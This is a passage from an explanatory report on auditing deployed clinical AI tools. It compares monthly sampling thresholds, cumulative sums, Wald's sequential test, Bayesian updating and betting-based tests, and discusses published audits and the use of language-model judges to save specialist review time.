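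Gondara and colleagues say that monthly portions give prompt warning of problems, but they don't say how many errors in one month should count as a warning. The registry needs such a number because the count will vary from month to month even if the model never changes.

### What one month's reviews can detect

If the model is wrong on 2% of reports, a portion of 126 contains 2.5 errors on average. By chance alone, about 8% of months will have no errors and 11% will have five or more. The chance of exactly k errors is

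C(126, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁶⁻ᵏ

where p is the error rate and C(126, k) is the number of ways to choose k reports from 126. Adding up these chances for every count at or above a threshold gives the chance of an alarm. The table does this for three thresholds.

| Errors that trigger an alarm | False alarm in a given month (true rate 2%) | At least one false alarm in a year | Alarm in a given month if the rate is 4% | If it is 6% | If it is 15% |
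|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 4.2% | 40% | 39% | 77% | Over 99.9% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 15% | 24% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 or more | 0.4% | 5% | 13% | 49% | 99.9% |

With an alarm at six errors, the registry would almost certainly catch a rise in the error rate to 15% in the first full month. It would probably miss a doubling to 4% in any one month, and would have a 23% chance of missing it three months in a row.

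The registry's first model was wrong on about one report in five overall, so a single month's portion would have contained about 25 errors instead of 2.5, enough to show that the model was poor.

A review of just 20 cases can reveal a large fault. *Value of small sample sizes in rapid-cycle quality improvement projects* (Etchells, Ho and Shojania, 2015) gives the example of a hospital that wants staff to check the medicines of at least 80% of newly admitted patients against what those patients took at home. An audit of 20 admissions finds that staff did so for only 10. If the true rate were 80%, a result that low would occur in about three of every 1,000 such audits. The audit is too small to show whether the true rate is 30% or 70%, but both are unacceptable, so the hospital can start fixing the problem. To show that a rate of 75% falls short of 80%, the hospital would need to review 280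 charts.

In the registry, at least three errors in the first 20 reports would be strong evidence that the model's error rate was above 2%, because a model with a 2% error rate would make that many only 0.7% of the time. The first model would have made at least three errors in 20 reports 78% of the time, so 20 minutes of reading would probably have been enough to detect the problem.

Etchells and colleagues warn that small samples need careful handling. The conclusion stands if staff can't find one of 21 charts, but the audit is useless if they can't find 20 of 40. A sample from a single weekend may also reflect the work of only two or three doctors. A monthly AI audit therefore needs outputs from the whole month and from all the scanners or clinics that use the tool, even if the specialist reads them in one sitting.

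Monthly reviews give early warning only if the reference standard is available soon. If auditors have to wait six months for a patient's outcome, they can't score January's portion until July. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest tracking an earlier outcome as well. A hospital whose tool predicts 30-day survival could also check how well the tool predicts survival at five days.

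### False alarms from repeated looks

An alarm set at six errors has a false-alarm rate of 4.2% a month, but the registry checks every month, so the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 1 − 0.958¹², or 40%. A registry that investigated every alarm would use specialists' time on a non-existent problem in two years out of five, and staff might stop taking the alarms seriously.

Testing the running total of results each month does not solve this. Twelve such tests at the usual 5% level give about a one in five chance of at least one false alarm. Zhou and colleagues point out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value as data arrive will eventually get a significant result, even if nothing is wrong.

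Surgeons faced this problem before AI auditors did. In September 2000, St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants because of concern about deaths, and newspapers reported that eight of the last ten patients had died. In *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004) applied seven statistical tests to all 371 transplants in the programme, using a death rate of 15% as the benchmark. Seventy-nine patients (21%) had died within 30 days.

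All seven tests gave a signal at some point, though one signal was for an improvement. At the end of the series, three tests indicated too many deaths and four did not. Testing the average death rate after every operation had a 17% chance of a false alarm over the whole series, although each test used the 5% level. Testing whether the death rate was above 20% had a 28% chance. Eight deaths in ten consecutive operations did occur, but at operation 230, years before the suspension. By the same 30-day measure, five of the last ten patients had died.

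Poloniecki and colleagues conclude that nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate of a test chosen after the bad results are known. A hospital should therefore write down its alarm rule before the first portion is reviewed. It should also choose how large a rise it wants to detect. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount, so that a trivial change does not trigger an alarm. It cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had any plan for surveillance after deployment.

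### Control charts and cumulative sums

The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. A control chart plots each month's result against limits that mark its normal range. Feng and colleagues explain that these limits separate common-cause variation, the unavoidable ups and downs of a stable system, from special-cause variation, which means something has changed. The upper limit is commonly set three standard deviations above the average. For the registry, this is 2.5 + 3 × 1.57, or 7.2 errors, so the alarm sounds at eight. This lowers the chance of a false alarm in a year from 40% to 5%, but it also lowers the chance of catching a rise in the error rate to 4% in a given month, from 39% to 13%.

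A control chart of this kind treats every month separately, so five errors a month for half a year would never cause an alarm. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward. Each month, the auditor takes the previous total, adds the new errors and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. For the registry, a convenient allowance is four, which lies between the 2.5 errors expected at a 2% error rate and the five expected at 4%:

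new total = the larger of 0 and (previous total + errors this month − 4)

The alarm sounds when the total reaches four. The table below illustrates this with an invented year in which the model's true error rate is 2% through June and 4% from July. The last column is for Wald's test, which the next subsection explains.

| Month | Errors in 126 reports | Cumulative sum | Running score in Wald's test |
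|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 0 | −1.17 |
| February | 3 | 0 | −1.63 |
| March | 1 | 0 | −3.51 (accept 2%, restart) |
| April | 6 | 2 | 1.68 |
| May | 2 | 0 | 0.51 |
| June | 1 | 0 | −1.37 |
| July | 5 | 1 | −0.40 |
| August | 5 | 2 | 0.57 |
| September | 4 | 2 | 0.83 |
| October | 5 | 3 | 1.80 |
| November | 5 | 4 (alarm) | 2.77 |
| December | 5 | 5 | 3.74 (alarm) |

With the simple threshold of six, a registry would have had a false alarm in April and no alarm after the model became worse. The cumulative sum rose to two in April, returned to zero in May, and reached the alarm level in November, the fifth month of the higher error rate.

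The example was chosen to show the difference, so the long-run figures matter more. The cumulative sum has about a 9% chance of a false alarm in a year. If the error rate rises to 4%, the chance of an alarm is 54% within three months and 85% within six, with an average wait of four months. The nearest simple threshold, an alarm at seven errors, detects the rise about as quickly but has a 15% chance of a false alarm in a year. The cumulative sum therefore produces fewer false alarms without any extra reading, though four months at the higher rate would still mean about 850 additional errors.

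Tests on clinical software show the same compromise. *KAISEN* (2026) simulated a sudden shift in models that predict disease risk and varied the alarm limit of a cumulative sum. With the lowest limit, the method detected the shift in 41 of 48 runs, but 11 runs had at least one false alarm. Doubling the limit reduced the runs with false alarms to 3 and the detections to 38. Feng and colleagues simulated a tool that forecasts blood pressure, and a cumulative sum of its prediction errors gave an alarm five patients after the change. The hospital could score every patient because the forecasts could be checked automatically after a few minutes, whereas an audit that depends on specialists has far less data.

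### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for inspecting manufactured goods that lets the inspector stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To use it, an auditor chooses two possible error rates, here 2% and 4%, and calculates how many times more likely the results are if the true rate is 4% than if it is 2%. This number is the likelihood ratio, and auditors usually work with its logarithm so they can add up the evidence from each review.

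Each error adds ln(0.04 / 0.02), or 0.693, to the score, and each correct report adds ln(0.96 / 0.98), or −0.0206. In January, two errors and 124 correct reports give a score of 2 × 0.693 − 124 × 0.0206, or −1.17.

The auditor accepts the higher rate if the score reaches the upper limit, accepts the lower rate if it reaches the lower limit, and otherwise collects more data (Lauritzen, 2004, *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*). For a 5% risk of each kind of mistake, the limits are ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 and −2.94. In the invented year, the score falls below −2.94 in March, so the auditor accepts the 2% rate after 378 reports.

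For a one-off decision, such as whether to put a new model into use, stopping early can save a lot of reading. In continuing surveillance, the test has to start again after each decision. The second test in the table began in April. Its score fell below zero in the spring and was still negative when the model became worse, so it raised an alarm only in December. If the auditor had not restarted the test in March, the score at the end of the year would have been 0.23, far too low to raise an alarm.

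A cumulative sum avoids this build-up of credit by resetting to zero whenever it would become negative. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of deaths in intensive care units, applied the same reset to Wald's scores, with limits of 2.9 for a 5% risk of error and 4.6 for a 1% risk.

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied Wald's test to two British medical scandals: the deaths of infants after heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary, and the murders of patients by Harold Shipman, a family doctor. The tests were risk-adjusted, meaning the expected number of deaths depended on how ill or old the patients were. The Bristol data continued to 1995, but the test could have given an alarm after a national surgical register for 1991 was published. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or only in 1997, depending on the data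 source and the death rate used for comparison.

That twelve-year gap is a warning for AI audits that the choice of a normal error rate can matter more than the choice of test. If the registry assumed a normal rate of 3% when the true rate was 2%, it would take much longer to notice a rise to 4%. Auditors should also adjust for risk by setting a higher expected error count for a month with many difficult scans than for a month of routine ones.

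Wald's test agreed fairly well with official results for Massachusetts hospitals. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied it to 23,020 heart bypass operations, one year at a time, to find hospitals where the odds of death were at least double those expected. The test raised alarms for six hospital-years at three hospitals, while the state's public reports identified five at two hospitals.

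*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes using cumulative sums and Wald's test in AI audits too, to track how often clinicians disagree with an automated judge. It does not report a trial of the idea.

### Group sequential boundaries

In a clinical trial, the people who assess the results usually examine the data at a few planned points, because meeting after every patient is impractical. Group sequential methods set a stricter standard for each analysis so that the overall risk of a false alarm stays at 5%.

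The two classic versions divide that risk differently. Pocock's method (1977) uses the same threshold every time, so with four quarterly looks the auditor needs a p-value below about 0.018 at each. O'Brien and Fleming's method (1979) starts very strict and loosens at each look. Its four limits are about 0.00005, 0.004, 0.019 and 0.043, so the last look is almost as sensitive as a single test at the end of the year.

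In the invented year, the registry would have counted a total of 6, 15, 29 and 44 errors by the end of each quarter. If the error rate had stayed at 2%, about 30 errors would be expected by the end of the year, and the p-value for 44 is 0.021. That is low enough to raise an alarm in December under O'Brien and Fleming's method, but slightly too high under Pocock's.

Both methods were slower than the cumulative sum because they combine all the results since January, including the good months. They suit a trial, where the difference between treatments should be roughly constant. In an audit, they are more useful for deciding whether a newly installed tool is acceptable than for detecting a change in an established one. Pocock's limits are better if the main concern is a tool that is bad from the first day.

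### Bayesian updating

Gondara and colleagues compare their monthly portions to a Bayesian clinical trial, in which researchers start with a distribution of plausible values, called a prior, and revise it with each new batch of data as patients join (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994). The comparison is loose because the registry's plan has a steady flow of data but no prior and no rule for acting on the result.

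A full version would be simple to calculate. Suppose the registry gives its earlier evidence the same weight as 100 reviews with 2 errors. The updated estimate is then

(2 + errors found) / (100 + reports reviewed)

In the invented year, the estimate at the end of June is 17/856, or 2.0%, and the probability that the true rate is above 3% is about 3%. That probability is easier to explain to a governance committee than a p-value, which is the probability of results at least as extreme if nothing had changed.

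By the end of December, the true rate has been 4% for six months, but the estimate has risen to only 2.9% and the probability of a rate above 3% is about 35%. The estimate lags because the formula gives January's reports the same weight as December's. If the registry had returned to its original prior in July, the estimate would be 3.6% and the probability more than 80%. Auditors can address this lag by giving older results less weight or by using a statistical model that allows the rate to change.

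Bayesian updating also doesn't remove the problem of repeated looks. If the registry investigates whenever the probability of a rate above 3% passes some level, this rule has its own false-alarm rate, which the registry should find by simulation before adopting the rule. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) found that Bayesian monitoring with a suitable prior could perform similarly to a cumulative sum, but it took hours to run instead of seconds. That study used a complicated model of patient risk, whereas the update for a plain count of errors takes one line in a spreadsheet.

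### Tests that stay valid at every look

The betting method that Zhou and colleagues used to search for weak groups can also monitor a random monthly sample. In its simplest form, the auditor's stake is Wald's likelihood ratio. The alarm again sounds when the stake reaches 20 times its starting value, and the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5% however often the auditor checks. The department can therefore read an extra batch when a specialist has a free afternoon, or skip August, without recalculating the alarm threshold.

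A stake placed in January does badly if the model doesn't get worse until July. By December of the invented year, it would be worth only 1.3 times its starting value. Zhou and colleagues describe a version that splits the stake among many possible starting points. With a twelfth of the stake on each month, the total is about 11 in November and 31 in December, so the alarm comes in December. The part placed on July makes up nearly half of the final total.

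The cumulative sum was a month faster in this example, but it has about a 9% chance of a false alarm in a year, compared with at most 5% for the betting method. For a fixed monthly schedule, the cumulative sum is probably the best choice for most departments, because staff can keep it on paper and see how close it is to the limit. The betting method is worth the extra trouble if the schedule is irregular or if a false alarm would be expensive.

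### Quarterly samples at Aravind Eye Hospital

One of the longest published audits of a medical AI in use took place in southern India. In 2018, Aravind Eye Hospital began working with Google and its sister company Verily on a program called ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment). ARDA grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness if not treated in time. It has since screened more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu, including many in places without an ophthalmologist.

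*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a schedule in which the team drew roughly 400 photographs at random about once a quarter from all uses of the program, at Aravind and elsewhere. Three ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 in the United States graded each photograph. The published results cover 4,537 photographs from Aravind, each from a different patient, taken at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. They include only photographs on which the three graders reached a consensus.

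This was less than 1% of the patients screened, but still required more than 13,000 gradings. The graders were American, so the audit did not take time from Aravind's own ophthalmologists. Brant and colleagues call the process costly, and few hospitals could pay for it without a partner like Google. Many of the researchers worked for Google, so the company was reporting on its own product.

The graders could assess 3,941 of the photographs, and 146 of these (3.7%) showed severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages. The second group of results covers all sight-threatening disease, which also includes diabetic macular oedema, swelling at the centre of the retina.

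| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | All sight-threatening disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among gradable photographs | 146 | 398 |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 97.0% (92.6% to 99.2%) | 95.9% (93.0% to 97.4%) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 96.4% (95.7% to 97.0%) | 94.9% (94.1% to 95.7%) |
| Share of positive results that were correct | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| Patients with the disease whom ARDA would not have referred | 0% | 3.7% |

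ARDA graded four of the 146 patients with severe or proliferative disease as moderate. The programme also refers patients with moderate disease, so all 146 would still have seen a specialist. By the rule of three, the true share of such patients who would not be referred could be as high as 2%. ARDA also rejected more photographs as ungradable for retinopathy than the ophthalmologists did (21% compared with 13%). The programme refers those patients as well, which is safe but adds to the specialists' work.

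These results are good and the full sample is large enough to support them, but a single quarter's sample is much less informative. Over 55 months, the 146 severe cases average about eight per quarter. Even if ARDA missed none of the eight, its true miss rate could be as high as 31%, since 0.69⁸ is about 5%. If its sensitivity fell from 97% to 80%, the next quarter's sample would have only a 50% chance of including two or more misses. A quarter also has about 200 gradable photographs without severe disease, enough to estimate specificity to within about 2.5 points, so the same schedule is fairly good at detecting a rise in false alarms but poor at detecting a rise in missed disease.

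### What a yearly average hides

Combining portions gives a precise average, but that average may not describe the tool at any particular time. The invented year ends with 44 errors in 1,512 reports, or 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 3.9%. A registry that accepts error rates up to 4% would approve the model. In the second half of the year alone, however, the rate was 3.8%, with an interval extending to 5.5%. A late failure is even harder to detect from the average. A model with an error rate of 2% from January through November and 15% in December would average 3.1% for the year.

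The published Aravind results combine more than four years. If all four severe cases that ARDA graded too low had come from the same quarter, ARDA would have recognised only about half of that quarter's severe cases, and the overall sensitivity would still be 97%. The combined figures give no reason to think this happened, but they can't rule it out. Results by quarter or by year would help, even with wide intervals.

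A fault at one of the 45 sites would barely change Aravind's overall figures either. Splitting the reviews into monthly portions makes such a fault harder to find, because each portion contains only a few patients from any small site. Auditors therefore need reviews from several months to examine a site, and have to combine sites to examine a single month.

A hospital can reduce the problem by publishing results for the latest three or six months next to the yearly figure. If it replaces or repairs the model during the year, it should not combine results from before and after the change. For the registry, a repair in July would leave about 750 reports on the new version by December, half the number its equivalence test requires. The registry would have to keep reading into the following summer or accept a wider margin.

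### Steady portions and extra portions after updates

Feng and colleagues distinguish changes that a hospital can anticipate, such as a new treatment policy, from those that nobody announces. Hospitals can usually anticipate software updates, and Brant and colleagues note that an update meant to improve an algorithm can make it worse. A hospital that knows the date of an update can have specialists review outputs from the first few days after it instead of waiting for the next monthly portion.

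The registry could offset this by shrinking its regular portions. Both plans below use 1,512 reviews a year and assume a normal error rate of 2%.

| | Steady plan | Plan with extra portions |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reviews | 12 portions of 126 | 12 portions of 84 |
| Reviews after updates | None | 4 portions of 126 |
| Monthly alarm | 6 errors | 5 errors |
| False alarm in a given month | 4.2% | 2.7% |
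| Chance of catching a rise to 4% in a given month | 39% | 25% |
| Chance of catching a rise to 15% in the first week after an update | No reviews until the end of the month | Over 99.9% |

If an update raises the error rate to 15%, finding this after one week instead of four prevents about 950 errors. An extra portion is much less useful if the rate rises only to 4%. It has a 39% chance of revealing the rise, and the smaller monthly portions then take longer to find it. The choice depends on whether the registry is more worried about sudden failures after updates or slow deterioration between them. As a compromise, the registry could keep all twelve portions at 126 and, in months with an update, read that month's portion right after it, which needs no extra hours.

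Some of the reviews still need to be spread evenly through the year because auditors don't know when some changes happen. A clinic may buy a new camera, or a laboratory may change the wording of its reports, without telling the auditors. If all the reviews followed announced updates, nobody would check the outputs in the months when such a change took effect.

For tools that sort images or reports, a hospital can also run the updated version on cases that specialists have already judged. If it has kept 1,000 reviewed reports, it can compare the two versions' error rates without asking the specialists to read anything again. This is a good first check, but like rerunning a manufacturer's old test images, it can't reveal a problem caused by new equipment. It also works poorly for scribes, since a new version writes different notes that someone has to judge.

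Automatic checks can catch some update faults even faster. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes a trial of a health app that adapted to its users. Routine failure monitoring revealed a data-collection problem caused by software updates, and the team fixed it within days. The paper notes that without such monitoring, researchers would discover these faults only after a trial had ended.

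After an update, auditors also have to decide what to compare the new results with. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed system for supervising clinical AI agents, sets a new baseline for its cumulative sum whenever the model changes. Restarting the sum at zero makes sense because the old version's errors are weak evidence about the new one. But recalculating the normal error rate from the new version's outputs is risky. If an update raised the rate from 2% to 4%, the auditors would treat 4% as normal and the alarm might never sound. The registry should keep 2% as its standard for every version unless it has decided a higher rate is acceptable.

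## Using automated checks to save specialist time

A registry that spreads its reviews over the year still needs specialists to read every report in the sample. Software can check thousands of outputs in the time a specialist takes to check a few, but it makes mistakes too. Hospitals can use it to sort outputs so that specialists read only the doubtful ones, to score every output, or to supplement a small number of specialist reviews with many automated scores.

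### Sorting scans by how many models agree

Many commercial radiology products give the hospital a result but no access to the model behind it. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, describe a monitor from Stanford that needs only the product's result. They trained five other models to detect bleeding inside the skull on CT. Each model classifies every scan, and the level of concern depends on the share of the five that match the deployed AI's result.

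If the AI reports bleeding and all five models agree, the radiologist can be more confident in the result. If two or fewer agree, the radiologist gets a warning and should read the scan without relying on the AI. If the AI reports no bleeding, the radiologist gets the warning only if all five models disagree.

The team tested the monitor on 2,919 scans, 45% of which showed bleeding, using a product that the FDA had cleared.

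| | AI correct | AI wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the AI | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

A radiologist who read only the scans in the second row, 45% of the total, would find 77% of the AI's errors. The 138 errors in the first row are harder to find because nothing marks those scans as doubtful. Judging by the published counts, 117 of them were missed bleeds. Most of the 138 scans showed either very faint bleeding or something that looked like blood, and all six models misread them.

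The warnings are more useful for scans that the AI flagged than for scans that it cleared. At a prevalence of 5%, rereading the flagged scans that triggered a warning would raise accuracy among flagged scans by 38%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. Among cleared scans, accuracy would rise by 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Fang and colleagues consider that gain too small to justify the false alarms for a working radiologist. They calculated both gains by assuming that radiologists would correct every error in the scans they reread.

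The trade looks better for an audit. The figures work out to about 18 warnings per 1,000 cleared scans, 4 of them for missed bleeds. If auditors picked 18 cleared scans at random instead, they would probably find no missed bleeds. But about 22 of the 1,000 scans would contain a missed bleed, so the warnings would reveal only about a fifth of them. Auditors would still need a random sample of cleared scans to estimate how many bleeds the AI misses.

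Few hospitals could build such a monitor themselves, because every new task needs its own labelled set. The five models were trained on 18,370 labelled scans, although the benefit of adding more levelled off after about 10,000. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) also report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that the monitor's performance varied with patients' gender, age and race. They want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring as a condition of deployment.

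If a product shows its confidence in each result, a hospital can use that to choose which scans a specialist reviews. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (2026), sending every scan with a confidence below 60% to a radiologist added 73 scans to the review, or about 2.5% of the total, and reduced missed bleeds from 19 to 16.

Sorting can also direct specialists to faulty reference answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used language models to recompute 1,047 answers in a widely used test of medical calculations. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers without seeing either version. They agreed with the new answer 74% of the time and with the original 20% of the time. The 20% does not apply to the rest of the test, because the team chose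 those 50 for being disputed. Across the whole set, the team estimates that at least 27% of the original answers were wrong or impossible to compute.

### Accepting outputs automatically

A hospital could go further and accept the least doubtful outputs without clinician review. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, by Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), proposes a rule for when this is acceptable. They tested it mainly on a small language model that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. The same model then rereads the evidence, without the diagnosis or its reasoning, and rates whether the evidence is enough to support a diagnosis. The half of the cases with the highest ratings become candidates for automatic acceptance.

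Before launch, the hospital tries this on 120 to 300 of its own cases with known diagnoses. It may accept cases automatically only if the lower confidence bound on accuracy in the accepted half is at least 95%. The bound, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where n is the number of accepted cases, p is the share of them that were correct, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. With 300 test cases, the model accepts 150. Three errors among them give a bound of 95.1%, which passes, and four give 94.2%, which fails. With 120 test cases the model accepts 60, and a single error is enough to fail.

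If the bound is too low, the hospital can have the model repeat each consultation five times and accept the cases with the most consistent diagnoses. If that fails too, clinicians review every case. Qiu and colleagues simulated the procedure 200 times for each of four groups of patients.

| Cases | Correct diagnoses in the accepted half | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 551 with common acute conditions | 98.9% | Automatic acceptance after one run |
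| 599 with acute abdominal pain | 96.7%, or 99.0% with five runs | Automatic acceptance after five runs |
| 274 from nine groups of specialties | 55.5% | Clinicians review everything |
| 181 with liver cancer | 98.9% | Clinicians review everything |

The liver cancer result looks odd beside the first row, probably because the test set was smaller and the one error usually turned up among its only 60 accepted cases, causing a failure. The rule is appropriately strict when data are scarce. In every group, at most 3.5% of simulations ended with automatic acceptance being approved but then falling short of 95% on new cases.

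Running the model five times helps if its errors vary from run to run. Accuracy in the accepted half fell to 94.5% when the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions from the liver records, and to 84.6% when they removed the imaging reports entirely. With that information missing, the model made some of the same errors in all five runs, so consistent answers did not show that the diagnosis was correct.

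Qiu and colleagues did not measure clinician time, so the time saved is unknown. Accepting the AI's diagnosis in half the cases would probably save less than half the work. In the first group, the cases left for clinicians included 85 of the 88 wrong diagnoses, so clinicians would have to correct nearly a third of the cases they reviewed. The researchers also advise hiding the AI's diagnosis from these clinicians to avoid automation bias, but doing so may slow each review.

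The bound applies only to the cases in the test, so a hospital has to keep checking a random sample of accepted cases after launch. Reviewing 150 of them at ten minutes each takes 25 hours.

### Language models as judges

An automated judge is a program, usually a language model, that scores AI outputs in place of a specialist. Croxford and colleagues reported that their judge cost 5 cents per summary of patient records. At that rate, scoring 10,000 summaries would cost about $500, while physicians spending ten minutes on each summary would need almost 1,700 hours.

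The judge's scores were close to those of the seven physicians. On 40 test summaries, the intraclass correlation between the two was 0.82, where 1 means identical scores. In the earlier study that developed the scoring form, the correlation among physicians was 0.87. The comparison used the median of seven runs of the judge, which would raise the cost to about 35 cents per summary. On a second task, summarising a patient's diagnoses, the correlation fell to 0.71. A panel of models that discussed each summary did worse than the best single model, partly because the discussions tended to end in high scores.

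Results for other outputs vary more. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), a judge's scores for AI-written intake notes correlated with physicians' scores at 0.66 to 0.86 on one of two datasets. Correlation is a lenient measure, since a judge that scored every note one point higher than the physicians did would still correlate perfectly with them. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends testing a judge on each criterion separately, because a judge that is good at checking facts may be poor at checking whether a treatment is safe.

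In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. A judge passed if it scored the flawed note lower than the intact one, so guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight judge designs, the success rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered content but only 50% to 63% for omissions. Published audits of AI scribes have found that omissions make up 54% to 86% of all errors, so these judges are weakest at detecting the most common kind of error.

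Fox and colleagues' proposed explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to check. The judge can compare an invented finding with the transcript. For example, *One note in three* found that two of three commercial scribes had recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

Rewording the judge's instructions or having several judges vote did not solve the problem. Having the software list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note partly solved it. One version of this caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. A more expensive version caught 25%, wrongly flagged 3%, and named the missing fact. The lead author works for a company that evaluates AI, but the results are unfavorable to automated judges.

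In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. A hospital could therefore use software to look for invented content and have specialists concentrate on omissions.

### Flags when errors are rare

Even a fairly accurate automated judge produces mostly false flags if few outputs are wrong. In *RadCoT*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) guided seven language models through six checks of each radiology report, such as whether the measurements are consistent and whether the conclusion matches the findings. Of the 1,200 test reports, 900 contained errors. The average F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.77 with a simple prompt to 0.85 with the six checks.

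Errors are far less common in real reports than in the test set. The researchers therefore calculated results for realistic error rates, assuming that the software catches 75% of faulty reports and clears 91% of the others.

| Reports with an error | Flags per 1,000 reports | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct | Faulty reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 103 | 15 | 14.5% | 5 |
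| 10% | 156 | 75 | 48.1% | 25 |
| 20% | 222 | 150 | 67.6% | 50 |

The checks still save substantial time. Manual review takes three to eight minutes per report, so reading the 103 flagged reports takes 5 to 14 hours, compared with 50 to 133 hours for all 1,000. Keeping the radiologist's attention is harder, because at a 2% error rate they would see about six false flags for every correct one and could start dismissing them all. The researchers want a radiologist to judge every flag because of this risk, and because others may accept flags uncritically.

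RadCoT checks only the text. A report that confidently describes a normal lung will pass even if the scan shows a tumour, so such checks can't replace specialists who look at the images.

### Correcting a judge with a physician sample

A judge can also be wrong about how serious errors are. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 patient cases in stages and had AI systems decide at each stage what to do next. A language model then rated 50% of the decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the physician reference standard. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.54 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable and 0.21 for potential harm.

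Chen and colleagues therefore took their published rates from reviewers with clinical backgrounds and used the judge mainly to select trajectories (sequences of decisions) for review. They sampled 300 of the 1,289 trajectories, giving those the judge had marked as unsafe or unacceptable a higher chance of selection. Three reviewers rated every decision in each sampled trajectory without seeing the judge's ratings. The researchers then weighted each trajectory by the inverse of its chance of selection. The resulting rates correct for both the judge's false alarms and the harm it missed, because the sample also included trajectories the judge had cleared.

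The main finding was that checking only the final diagnosis can miss unsafe steps. In the hospital group, 55% of the trajectories that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one potentially unsafe decision (95% CI 43% to 67%).

Even that wide interval required 4,116 ratings of the 1,372 decisions in the 300 trajectories, which would take 343 hours at five minutes each. Senior physicians also settled the 23% of decisions on which the reviewers differed widely or disputed a critical action. The reviewers agreed poorly with one another on harm too, so the judge's low kappa partly reflects the difficulty of the question.

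### Combining many scores with few reviews

The trajectory audit used the judge to select cases. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses the judge's scores for the outputs that nobody reviewed. It starts from an identity. If 1 stands for an error and 0 for a correct output, then for every output

specialist's verdict = judge's verdict + (specialist's verdict − judge's verdict)

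The same is true of the averages over all outputs. The judge has scored everything, so the first average on the right is known. Specialists can estimate the second from a random sample, which gives

estimated error rate = judge's average over all outputs + average of (specialist − judge) over the reviewed outputs

Suppose a judge marks 600 of 10,000 notes as wrong, or 6%. Specialists review 200 of these notes, chosen at random, and find 10 errors. The judge missed 1 of those 10 and also marked 3 notes that the specialists consider correct. The average difference between the specialists' and the judge's marks is (1 − 3) / 200, or −1%, so the estimated error rate is 6% − 1% = 5%.

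The specialists alone would also have put the rate at 5%, so the benefit is in the precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance, which in simpler notation is

variance = p(1 − p)/N + [d − (p − θ)²]/n

Here N is the number of judged outputs, n is the number of specialist reviews, p is the share that the judge marks as wrong, θ is the error rate according to specialists, and d is the share of outputs on which the judge and specialists disagree. The second term comes from the differences between their verdicts. Each difference is 1, −1 or 0, so the squared differences average d, and subtracting the square of the mean difference gives the variance.

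Suppose specialists review 200 outputs, the automated judge checks 10,000, and the error rate is 5%. If the judge and the specialists disagree on 2% of outputs, equally often in each direction, the variance is 0.0475/10,000 + 0.02/200, or about 0.000105, nearly all of it from the second term. Specialists working alone would need about 450 reviews to match that. With 200 reviews, adding the judge reduces the margin of error from 3.0 percentage points to 2.0.

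If the judge and the specialists disagree on 6% of outputs, the variance of the estimate is about 0.000305, so 200 reviews combined with the judge are only as precise as about 156 reviews alone. The judge makes the estimate less precise because the differences between its verdicts and the specialists' vary more than the specialists' verdicts do. In this example, the judge stops helping when disagreement reaches about 4.7%.

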